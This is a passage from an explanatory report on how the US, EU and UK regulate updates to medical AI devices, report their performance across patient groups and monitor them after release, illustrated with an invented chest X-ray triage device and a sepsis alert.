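| Patients | Images | Caught by version 2.1 | Caught by version 2.2 | Change |
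|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and under | 400 | 362 (90.5%) | 388 (97%) | +6.5 points |
| Over 80 | 100 | 88 (88%) | 82 (82%) | −6 points |
| All | 500 | 450 (90%) | 470 (94%) | +4 points |

Version 2.2 catches 20 more cases than version 2.1 and easily passes the overall test. But sensitivity in patients over 80 fell by 6 points, twice the permitted drop, so the company can't release it under the plan.

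The limit applies even though more patients would benefit from the update than lose. It is set in advance so that the company can't decide, after seeing the results, that older patients matter less than a product launch. The company can still make its case to the FDA in a new 510(k) submission, or add more images of older patients to the training data and test again, preferably on new images. Releasing version 2.2 only for patients aged 80 and under would change who the device is for, and that change isn't listed in the plan.

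Outsiders would find one exception hard to check. The FDA lets a company repeat a test if an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan itself. That is reasonable if, for example, the test used corrupted image files. But the company does the investigating, and it could argue that a drop of six cases in 100 was due to chance unless the plan specifies how to handle statistical uncertainty. An FDA inspector can read the record of the failed test.

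Comparing each version only with the one before can also miss a gradual decline. If each release had to stay within 3 points of the last, sensitivity in patients over 80 could fall from 88% to 85%, 82% and then 79% in three releases, and every release would pass. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version before it. The comparison with the original would expose the decline.

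A more serious flaw in the invented plan is that it sets no limit on false alarms. At the hospital where one X-ray in fifty shows a pneumothorax, version 2.1 produces about 67 flags per 1,000 images. A new version with 94% sensitivity but a specificity of 90%, down from 95%, would produce about 117, and 98 of them would be wrong. It could still pass every test in the plan. The FDA suggests that developers explain how they will keep a gain in sensitivity from lowering specificity too much, so a careful reviewer would probably have asked for a limit on false alarms as well.

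Congress addressed a similar problem between companies by requiring a rival that uses the X-ray device as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Otherwise, successive devices could drift far from anything the agency had examined.

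### Significant changes in the EU

Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, a developer with a certificate must tell its notified body about any substantial changes it plans. It may need approval before making a change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use, though the procedure depends on the device's risk class and type of certificate. The industry usually calls such a change a "significant change", but the regulation uses that phrase for older devices still on sale under earlier law. The regulation has no counterpart to section 515C, although the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise it would introduce change control plans.

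Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the developer did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) does not count changes as substantial modifications if the developer determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

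The X-ray device doesn't learn after sale, because the company's staff retrain it and release a new version. This distinction probably doesn't matter, since the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes. If the company described the new scanners in its documentation and had the notified body assess the plan, it could avoid a second assessment under the AI Act, but it might still need approval for the same update under the device regulation. The AI Act also has no rule on how specific a plan must be, whereas the FDA asks for named changes and numerical pass marks. A notified body that accepted "periodic retraining to improve accuracy" as a plan would give up most of its control over later updates.

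MedTech Europe complained about unclear and duplicative concepts, including "substantial modification", according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates Key implications for MedTech* (2025). The manufacturers are right about "substantial modification", because two differently worded tests apply to the same change. The Commission's new power to trim duplicated duties won't solve this problem because it doesn't cover Article 43.

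The AI Act is better than American practice in one respect, since Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe any changes the developer determined in advance. The FDA recommends that a device's labelling leave out changes the company hasn't yet made, because they could confuse or mislead users. From August 2028, a hospital in Lyon would read in its manual that the X-ray device may soon accept other scanners, while one in Ohio would read only that a plan exists.

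### Great Britain and companies that sell everywhere

Great Britain's device regulations derive from the EU directives that the Medical Device Regulation replaced. A company whose certificate comes from a UK approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, must report substantial changes to that body. The regulations seem to contain nothing like section 515C. Great Britain still accepts CE-marked devices, so a British hospital may receive an update that only a notified body in the EU has assessed.

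The MHRA has supported change control plans for several years. In 2023 it published guiding principles for them with the FDA and Health Canada. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group that includes the American, EU and British regulators, adopted a very similar set in August 2026. According to IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. Neither document is binding, and the forum notes that some countries may not accept plans. British and American regulators were still developing frameworks for generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

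A company that sells the X-ray device worldwide may thus be able to release an update in the United States while its European customers wait for a notified body to review it. MedDeviceGuide warns that skipping a country's required review can lead to corrective action there, up to suspension of the company's certificate or licence. The safe course is to maintain different versions in different countries, which makes incident reports harder to compare.

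### How many devices have plans, and what the public can read

Almarie and colleagues read the FDA's summaries of all 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 and found predetermined change control plans for 28 of them (16.7%). Radiology had the most plans, with 15, but these covered only 12% of its 125 devices, compared with four of ten neurology devices and three of five anaesthesiology devices. American companies had plans for 24% of their devices and foreign companies for 11%.

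Medtech Insight's *Global 'Essential Principles' Of Safety And Performance* gives an undated total of around 107 devices with plans, which may include devices without AI. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised at least 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025. Even if all 107 devices with plans used AI, they would make up less than 9% of that total.

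Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers are unsure how to put the plans into practice, and that uptake is low partly because the guidance is recent. Companies that rarely retrain their models may also see no reason to write a plan. Other companies submit a plan but withdraw it during review, because the FDA can then authorise the device without the plan it found deficient.

Counts by kind of change are harder to find. The FDA's list of suitable changes includes retraining for accuracy, new equipment and better performance in particular patient groups. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes one case, Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer updated the diagnostic model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new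 version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients who were not in the training data. The company also had to check that the new version performed no worse in subgroups than the previous one. These conditions resemble the X-ray company's, but the specificity target adds the limit on false alarms that those conditions lacked.

The plan stays in the confidential submission, but the FDA's authorisation letter gives its title and version number. The agency recommends that the public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear about updates. Companies may still withhold trade secrets, so a reader of the X-ray device's summary might learn that the company can add scanners, but not that a 3-point limit protects patients over 80.

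The summary also won't show whether the company has ever used its plan, because it describes the device as the FDA authorised it and the agency doesn't ask for a new summary after each update. A new version generally needs a new device identifier, so a researcher might find out that version 2.2 exists but not how well it works. The FDA may not examine an update made under a plan either. When the company next makes a submission, it should summarise the changes, but the agency does not intend to review their adequacy again.

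### Whether users learn that the model has changed

American hospitals should learn about updates to devices that have predetermined change control plans, though FDA guidance recommends more disclosure than the law requires. Under section 515C, the FDA may require a plan to include notices to users if the device doesn't work as intended, but the statute doesn't require a notice for every successful update. The guidance recommends that the labelling mention the plan and warn that updates may change the device's performance, inputs or use. It also recommends that, after an update, the company describe what it changed, how the device now performs and which data it used.

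Suppose the company retrains the model again and version 2.3 passes. A useful notice might read:

> Version 2.3 replaces version 2.1 on 1 March. It accepts images from two more manufacturers' scanners, listed below. In our tests it caught 93% of pneumothoraces, up from 90%. In patients over 80 it caught 87%, down from 88%. False alarms are unchanged, at 5 per 100 X-rays without a pneumothorax. You can postpone installation for up to 60 days.

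A notice that mentions only "improved performance and wider compatibility" would also be accurate, but the hospital couldn't act on it. A hospital with many older patients most needs to know about the small drop in performance for that group, which is also the detail a marketing department is most likely to cut.

The timing of an update notice matters as much as its content. A hospital that tested version 2.1 on its own scanners can't assume the results apply to version 2.3 and needs a few weeks to repeat the test. IMDRF suggests a simple release note for minor updates and advance warning for major ones. The FDA asks developers whether users will be able to read the new labelling before an update or decline the update, and whether the company can restore an earlier version. These are questions for the company to consider, so hospitals that want such rights should put them in the contract.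 A right to refuse updates forever would be a mistake, because some hospitals would keep running versions with known faults.

The notice may also reach the wrong person. An administrator in the imaging department may read the email while the radiologist on the night shift sees the same worklist as before. The FDA suggests that developers consider how to show the version when someone reviews the output. Displaying a version number on the screen would cost almost nothing and would help prompt questions.

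Patients will rarely hear about an update. IMDRF counts patients as users only if they interact with the software, and someone having a chest X-ray does not. The FDA raises the possibility that a company might rerun old data through a new model and tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters. This would be valuable if a cancer-screening program had missed a small tumour, but pointless for a pneumothorax from last year.

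None of this applies to the sepsis alert while its developer relies on the exemption from device law. The company can replace version 3.2 without anyone's approval, and from 28 December 2026 it won't have to tell the hospital unless their contract requires it.

### Models that keep learning

Some developers would like a model to update itself continuously from patient data while in use. Supporters argue that such a model can adapt to new equipment and patients before its accuracy suffers. The main objection is that the model may come to differ from the version the FDA reviewed, a concern raised in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*.

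The FDA will consider plans for continuous learning in which software makes the changes automatically, but it warns of the added complexity and suggests limits on how much the model may change. In the EU, Article 43(4) of the AI Act explicitly allows for systems that continue to learn. The law firm DLA Piper nevertheless listed the risks of continuous learning and "weight updates" among the questions that still need official guidance or a revision of device law.

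The practical obstacle is testing. If the X-ray model changed every night, the company would need to test 365 versions a year. Three radiologists can't label a fresh set of images every day, and if the company reuses one set, the model may slowly adapt to it. Updates could also reinforce the model's mistakes. Suppose it fails to flag a small pneumothorax, and a tired radiologist, reassured by the missing flag, reports the image as normal. The model is then trained on that report, which marks its miss as correct.

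Companies could use another AI model to grade the new versions, which would be faster than hiring radiologists. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans sets no validation thresholds for language models used as judges. The paper proposes that when a company uses such a judge to select an update, it should document an independent clinical evaluation of that update under the plan's modification protocol. Nobody has yet shown how well this would work, but the reasoning is sound, because a judge that misses the same errors as the model will approve them.

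A sensible compromise is to let the model learn continuously in the company's computers and release a version only after it passes a fixed test. This gives up some speed, and the result is hardly different from ordinary retraining. For most diagnostic tools the loss is small, since chest X-rays don't change much from one week to the next. The case for faster updates is stronger when a new disease appears or a hospital replaces all its scanners at once. (Updates to another company's foundation model are harder to control, because the device's developer may not decide when they happen.)

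### Models adapted to one hospital

A developer can also adapt a model to a single hospital. The FDA allows plans to include such local changes if the developer explains which local conditions justify them. In one FDA example, software recommends ventilator settings, and the developer retrains it for particular sites and releases the new version only there.

A model trained mostly on data from elsewhere may fit a hospital with unusual patients or old equipment badly, so such a hospital has good reason to want a local version. But local versions are difficult to test. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year and one in fifty shows a pneumothorax. Of those 200 cases, perhaps 40 are in patients over 80. In a group of 40, a drop of 3 percentage points is about one patient, so a year of the hospital's own data would be too little to determine whether the local version had broken the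 plan's subgroup limit.

If 200 hospitals each have their own version of a model, the figures in the manual may not describe any of them. A fault found at one hospital is also weaker evidence that the others have the same fault. Companies can reduce these problems by testing every local version on a shared set of images as well as on local ones, and by keeping local adjustments within a narrow range.

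Choosing an alert threshold that the developer has tested and described in the manual is ordinary use of the product, but hospital staff who retrain the model on their own images have made a different product. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties, and EU device law has a similar rule. Few hospitals could meet those duties, so these rules will discourage most from retraining a commercial device. That is probably good for safety at hospitals without data scientists, but it may also stop a capable university hospital from fixing a fault that the developer has ignored.

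American rules are less settled for models that hospitals build and use themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reported that Gottlieb opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated, and that three experts it interviewed supported his plan. Academic centres have the staff to test their own models, but they also have an interest in finding that the models work. A separate framework would need to require at least what the X-ray company has to provide, including pass marks set before the test and a record of the versions that failed.

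## Reporting performance across patient groups

Version 2.2 of the invented X-ray triage device caught more pneumothoraces overall but fewer in patients over 80. The company noticed the drop only because its plan required it to track results for that group separately. Subgroup performance is a model's accuracy in one group of patients, such as an age band, a sex or an ethnic group. A developer can usually calculate it from existing test results if it knows which patients belong to which group.

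### Four measures, and why they can conflict

Suppose a sepsis alert monitors 1,000 older and 1,000 younger inpatients, and 200 of the older patients and 50 of the younger ones develop sepsis.

| Measure | Meaning | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Specificity | Share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag | 720 of 800 (90%) | 855 of 950 (90%) |
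| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that are correct | 160 of 240 (67%) | 40 of 135 (30%) |

The fourth measure, calibration, compares predicted risks with actual outcomes. If a model gives 100 older patients each a 30% risk of sepsis, about 30 of them should develop it, and the same should hold for 100 younger patients given that risk. If only 15 of the younger patients develop sepsis, the model overstates their risk.

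The alert in the table has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, but its positive predictive value is much lower for younger patients because sepsis is rarer among them. In that group, 70% of alerts are false. For the same reason, the X-ray device's flags were less reliable at a hospital with few pneumothoraces.

The company could try to make the predictive values equal. To reach 67% in younger patients while still catching 40 cases, it would have to cut false alarms in that group from 95 to 20. Without a better model, it could do that only by raising the threshold for younger patients, and the alert would then miss more of their sepsis. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2016 that an imperfect test can't have the same sensitivity, specificity and predictive value in two groups if the disease is more common in one of them. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan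 proved a similar result for calibration that year.

Developers and critics can therefore often choose measures that support opposite conclusions about whether a tool is fair. The choice of measure should depend on which error does more harm. A missed case of sepsis can kill, so sensitivity probably matters most here, but nurses who get mostly false alarms may stop responding. The simplest safeguard is to publish the counts, as in the table, because readers can then calculate the first three measures themselves.

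The conflict also appears in real data. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a research model to find enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was higher in Black patients than in White patients (60% vs. 43%), but its specificity was lower (89% vs. 94%). This means it missed a larger share of White patients who had the condition and raised false alarms for a larger share of Black patients who didn't. It ranked patients by risk almost equally well in both groups, which suggests that much of the gap comes from using one threshold for everyone.

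### What a headline figure can hide

Suppose the X-ray company runs a larger test with 1,000 patients who have a pneumothorax. The device finds 900 of them, a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 92%. Forty of the patients belong to one ethnic minority, and the device finds only 30 of them, or 75%. It finds 870 of the other 960, or 90.6%. The small group lowers the overall sensitivity by only about 0.6 percentage points, so nobody could detect the problem from the overall figure alone.

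The result could have been much worse. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the lowest sensitivity that a group could have:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ the group's share of patients

In the example, the group's share is 0.04 and the formula gives a number below zero, so the device could have missed all 40 patients and still scored 90% overall. The lowest possible sensitivity is higher for larger groups. Walston and colleagues calculate that a chest X-ray product with an overall sensitivity of 84% could have a sensitivity as low as 66% in women if women made up 47% of the patients. The formula should use the group's share of patients who have the disease. Walston and colleagues used the share of all patients, which gives the same answer only if the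 disease is equally common in each group.

The size of the gap in the example is very uncertain. The device found 30 of 40 cases, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 60% to 86%. It might be about 5 points worse for this group than for other patients, or about 30 points worse. To narrow the interval to 5 points either side, the company would need about 290 patients with a pneumothorax from this group. If one X-ray in fifty shows the condition, the company would have to collect about 14,500 X-rays from this group alone.

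Published tests are often too small to compare performance even between men and women. For tuberculosis software with a target sensitivity of 90%, Walston and colleagues estimate that a study needs at least 139 infected patients of each sex. They suspect that 14 of the 21 datasets they examined were too small. One had 1,232 patients but needed about 2,800.

A subgroup result such as "30 of 40" is useful even with a wide confidence interval, though companies sometimes cite small numbers as a reason to leave such results out. A hospital that serves many patients from the group would know to run its own check. Researchers could combine the result with those from other tests, which they can't do if every company withholds results from small samples.

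### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known biased clinical algorithm helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. Almarie and colleagues recall that it underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used health spending as a stand-in for medical need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem in 2019 using records from a large hospital. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

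The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Its predictions were unfair because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. A subgroup report that compared predicted with actual costs would have shown almost nothing wrong.

Subgroup figures are therefore only as reliable as the reference standard used to calculate them. If the three radiologists who labelled the X-ray company's test images tended to miss small pneumothoraces in obese patients, the device could miss the same ones and still get a perfect score for that group.

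### What the FDA asks for

In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA warns that good results in some groups may hide poor results in others. It recommends that developers plan their subgroup analyses before testing and generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital site and equipment. Where relevant, they should add conditions of use, such as the user's skill. If a device works badly in a group, the agency may consider it unsafe for those patients and narrow its approved use.

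The draft is more lenient about sample size. A company that makes a specific claim about a group, such as that the device works as well in women as in men, should test enough patients to support it. A company that makes no such claim needs only "reasonable numbers" in each group. This is realistic, given the 14,500 X-rays in the example, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid making such claims. A company with no demographic data should explain why, justify testing without it and describe how it controls the resulting risk.

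The FDA also warns that models may learn shortcuts. If every melanoma photograph in the training data includes a ruler, the model may learn to detect rulers. Similarly, a model may learn to use demographic information because one group had more disease in the training data. Test data with the same flaw would hide the mistake, so the agency wants test images to come from different hospitals than the training images, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate.

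Unlike the draft, 21 CFR 892.2080 is binding, and it covers the X-ray device's category. The test data must contain enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance in each, and the labelling must summarise the results by relevant confounders. The rule's examples include associated diseases and imaging equipment but not age, sex or ethnicity, so the company and its FDA reviewer have to decide whether those count.

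### The US nondiscrimination rule

Under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, 45 CFR 92.210 forbids hospitals to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools" (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). The term covers any automated or non-automated tool that supports clinical decisions, including AI models and paper flowcharts.

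The rule applies to health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital and many insurers, and to programmes run by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It does not apply to developers that only sell software to these programmes.

Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have also had a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts both to identify tools that use inputs measuring any of the six characteristics and to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. Identifying these tools will be harder once ONC's source attributes end on 28 December.

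The regulation doesn't define "reasonable efforts". HHS said when it issued the regulation that it would consider the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A cautious hospital could list its tools, ask each vendor about the six characteristics and keep the answers. If it learned that its sepsis alert uses age, it could compare how many cases the alert catches in each age band and add nursing checks where the alert does badly. A large university hospital that had never asked its vendors anything would have trouble defending itself, but HHS would probably expect less of a rural hospital with no data staff.

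The main weakness is that the two duties depend on a tool's inputs rather than on the errors that affect patients. The X-ray device receives only an image, so a hospital could reasonably conclude that it need not identify or mitigate anything, even if the device misses a quarter of cases in one ethnic group. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but it doesn't require the hospital to look for such disparities. The two duties would have covered Obermeyer's cost algorithm only because it used age and sex.

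Most of the 2024 regulation survived a legal challenge. A federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the others, including Section 92.210, remain in force, according to HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026). The HHS Office for Civil Rights can investigate, order remedies and ultimately cut off federal funds. Enforcement over unintended gaps in accuracy seems unlikely for now, because an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to rules against practices that are neutral on their face but affect groups unequally.

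Public hospitals in Britain have a broader duty, because the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that a Welsh police force had breached this duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The developer had kept details of its training data secret, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. An NHS hospital that bought the X-ray device without asking for results by ethnic group would be in a similar position.

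### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system is for and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The developer must examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It must then take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. For devices, these duties begin in August 2028.

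Representative data may still include too few patients from a small group to show how well a system works for them. If an ethnic minority makes up 4% of the population, a perfectly representative test with 1,000 diseased patients includes 40 from that minority, as in the example. To measure the system's sensitivity in that group properly, the X-ray company would have to recruit a larger proportion of minority patients than their share of the population. The Act's wording doesn't clearly require that.

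A developer also needs to know who belongs to the group. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, which organisations may use only on limited grounds. Age and sex are not special categories. The original Article 10(5) let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, and the 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a. It also extended it to hospitals and other deployers, and to developers of other AI systems. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union sets six conditions:

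- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- technical limits restrict reuse, and strong security measures such as pseudonyms protect the data
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls
- no other party receives or sees the data
- the developer or deployer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
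- its records explain why it needed the data

The permission already applies, so that developers can prepare without waiting until 2028. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists it among eight changes to prioritise.

Two of the conditions could cause trouble. If nobody else may receive the data, a hospital in Lyon apparently can't use Article 4a to send patients' ethnic origin to the X-ray company. The hospital could instead run the test itself and send the company only the totals. The deletion rule is sensible for privacy, but the company needs the same labels to check that the bias hasn't returned in version 2.3. It may have to collect them again and justify doing so each time.

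Article 4a only gives hospitals a permission. The paragraph covering them, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. The permission also doesn't help where data were never recorded, and many European hospitals, including most in France, don't routinely record patients' ethnicity.

### Documenting who is in the data

The STANDING Together recommendations, published in final form in December 2024, address this problem in the health datasets themselves. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who create datasets and 11 are for people who use them.

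Dataset creators should explain where the data came from, who is in the dataset and who is missing, and how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity. If patients choose their own category at one hospital but a clerk guesses it at another, the same label means different things, and errors in the labels tend to make real gaps between groups look smaller. Dataset users should identify the groups at risk of harm, test performance in those groups and report any differences.

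The recommendations are voluntary, but a developer could follow them to show that it took Article 10 seriously, and a hospital could require them in a contract. They would have helped the companies in the 2022 transparency pilot, because those companies knew too little about their outside datasets.

### Where the law requires testing or publication

| Rule | Must anyone test performance by group? | Must anyone publish the results? |
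|---|---|---|
| General US device law | No general duty; the FDA recommends it and can ask for it | No |
| US rule for radiology triage devices | Yes, for "important cohorts", which need not include age, sex or ethnicity | No; a summary goes in the labelling |
| US nondiscrimination rule | No; hospitals must make reasonable efforts on certain tools | No |
| AI Act, developers of devices, from August 2028 | Yes, in effect: they must examine data for bias and document accuracy for the intended groups | No; hospitals receive group results "when appropriate" |
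| AI Act, hospitals | No | No |

None of these rules requires anyone to tell the public how well an AI device works for women, older people or ethnic minorities. If its exemption from device law holds, the sepsis alert's American developer won't have to test how well the alert works for these groups after 28 December.

### How often developers report on patient groups

Reporting is patchy because publication is mostly voluntary. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined public information on 903 devices and found a clinical study for 505 of them. The table compares their counts with those of Almarie and colleagues and of an earlier review that Salih and colleagues cite.

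| Devices | Gave sex | Gave age | Gave race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 692 devices, earlier review | – | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| 505 devices with a clinical study, to August 2024 (Windecker and colleagues) | 145 (28.7%) | 117 (23.2%) | – |
| 168 devices authorised in 2024 (Almarie and colleagues) | 73 (43.5%) | – | 26 (15.5%) |

Reporting of race seems to have improved, from under 4% to about 15%, but the counts are rough because researchers apply different standards. Lin and colleagues found that patient demographics were reported for only 4.5% of 691 devices, while the earlier review found that ages were reported for 18.4% of almost the same number.

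These figures also mostly show who took part in the tests. A summary that gives the share of Black patients may not report how well the device worked for them. The fairness test that Salih and colleagues applied came closer to measuring this, and 130 summaries passed it, or 25% of the 519 they scored but only about 12% of the 1,105 they collected. The clearest sign of progress in any of these studies is the rise in the share of scored summaries that passed, from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025.

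Journal articles also often omit performance by patient group. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products on the market. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients in at least one demographic group, but only 77 also gave the product's performance for that group. Only eight reported both by race or ethnicity. Neither newer studies nor those without manufacturer funding were significantly more likely to report subgroup results.

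*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product approved in Japan with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three of the 20 products reviewed did have results by scanner manufacturer, so developers can report performance by group, at least for equipment. One product detected 65% of lung nodules on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners.

Researchers have often found gaps in performance between patient groups when they have looked for them. Almarie and colleagues cite a review in which nine of 11 studies of AI for heart disease showed significant differences between racial or ethnic groups. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, which covered 27 studies, also found differences in accuracy in several of them. Journals may be more likely to publish a study that finds a gap, so the share of all AI tools with such gaps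 is probably lower than nine in 11.

### Whether subgroup results mislead

Anyone who checks enough patient groups is likely to find a difference by chance. If a developer compares 20 groups that don't really differ, using the usual 5% cut-off, it has about a 64% chance of at least one false finding. A hospital might then stop using a device for patients it would have helped.

If the device's true sensitivity for the 40 patients in the X-ray example were 90%, it would miss ten or more of them only about once in 200 tests. Missing that many is strong evidence of a real gap if the company had planned to examine this group. If the company had instead searched through 20 groups of the same size, the chance that at least one would look this bad rises to about 10%, and the result is only a reason to test again.

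Reporting results by patient group may also hide the real cause of a performance gap. Bissoto and colleagues note that apparent gaps between men and women on chest X-rays often come from tubes and other support devices. A company that collected more images of women to close such a gap could be addressing the wrong cause. When the researchers used software to sort 22,281 test images into 15 groups, sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%, compared with 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded characteristics. Part of that wider range arises because the software used the model's own predictions to form the groups. But the model performed poorly on one group marked by pacemakers, which a report by age, sex and race would not have revealed.

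These are good arguments for choosing the main groups in advance, reporting all of them with counts and confidence intervals, and checking any surprising result on new patients, but weak arguments for not reporting subgroup results at all. A false alarm about a subgroup means the company has to run another test, whereas a real gap that nobody looks for can harm patients for years. With small samples, companies also often make the opposite mistake of finding no significant difference and concluding that there is none.

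### Race as an input

Developers disagree about whether a model should use a patient's race. Critics object that race is a social category and a poor substitute for whatever biological or social factor is at work. Their strongest example is a 2009 formula that estimated kidney function from a blood test and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. This raised a result of 18 to about 21. Patients in the United States can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so the adjustment could delay a Black patient's place in the queue. A national task force recommended a formula without race in 2021, and the transplant network later made hospitals correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had delayed.

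Removing race from a model can also do harm. Sara Khor and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model predicting the return of colorectal cancer made more errors for some minority patients when race and ethnicity were left out. Including them made its performance more equal. Removing race may also fail to stop a model from using it. Walston and colleagues point out that AI can recognise demographic groups in medical images without being trained to, and may use them as a shortcut.

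The American nondiscrimination rule allows race as an input but requires hospitals to identify tools that use it and reduce the risk of discrimination. This seems right, because neither including race nor excluding it is safe for every model. A developer should build the model both ways, compare the errors in each group, and look for a direct measurement that could replace race. For kidney function, a second blood test, cystatin C, can largely replace it. If the model still uses race, the developer should be able to show which patients would be worse off without it. Comparing errors by group requires a record of patients' race even when the final model doesn't use it.

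## Monitoring, incident reports and hospital audits after release

Even a thorough test before release, with results for every patient group, covers only the patients and equipment of that time. A hospital may then use the model for years, and its performance can change even if the developer never modifies it. Researchers call this problem drift.

### How an unchanged model gets worse

In the simplest kind of drift, only the number of sick patients changes. Suppose a sepsis alert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital uses it on 1,000 inpatients.

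| Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20 (2%) | 16 | 98 | 14% |

Sepsis might become rarer because the hospital opens a ward for planned surgery or gets better at preventing infections. The alert still catches four cases in five, but nurses now get about six false alerts for each correct one, up from between two and three. The total number of alerts falls from 135 to 114, so a manager who only counts alerts might think the tool has improved.

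Sensitivity and specificity can also fall, for example when a new laboratory analyser gives slightly higher lactate readings or doctors start ordering the test later. Andrew Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that when the COVID-19 pandemic began, the share of patients who set off the sepsis alert from Epic, the largest American medical-record software company, more than doubled at 24 hospitals. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alert off in April 2020 because of false alarms.

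Staff notice when a model raises far too many alarms. But if drift makes it miss more cases, they see fewer alerts, and most of them will welcome the change.

### Where developers and hospitals report harm

The main reporting duties for medical devices are as follows.

| Channel | Who reports | What they must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adverse-event reports | Developer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happen again | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
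| US adverse-event reports | Hospital | Deaths, to the FDA and the developer; serious injuries, to the developer | 10 working days |
| US corrections and removals | Developer | Fixes and withdrawals that reduce a risk to health | 10 working days |
| EU device vigilance | Developer | Serious incidents, including indirect harm | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat |
| AI Act, Article 73, for devices | Developer | Breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

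The FDA left incident reporting out of its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices and referred developers to the general rules. American hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. The FDA usually classes a correction that reduces a health risk as a recall, but a software recall rarely involves returning anything, since the developer can install a fix.

The EU Medical Device Regulation requires developers to collect data on how their devices perform after sale. They must also report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents, even if no single incident would justify a report. This duty suits AI well because it concerns error rates, but developers can only calculate those rates if hospitals tell them about errors. Great Britain introduced its own stricter rules on surveillance after sale in June 2025, with deadlines close to the EU's.

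Article 72 of the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to follow a written monitoring plan and to analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. Medical device developers can build this monitoring into the surveillance they already do. Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, to inform the developer, but it does not specify how much data they must share.

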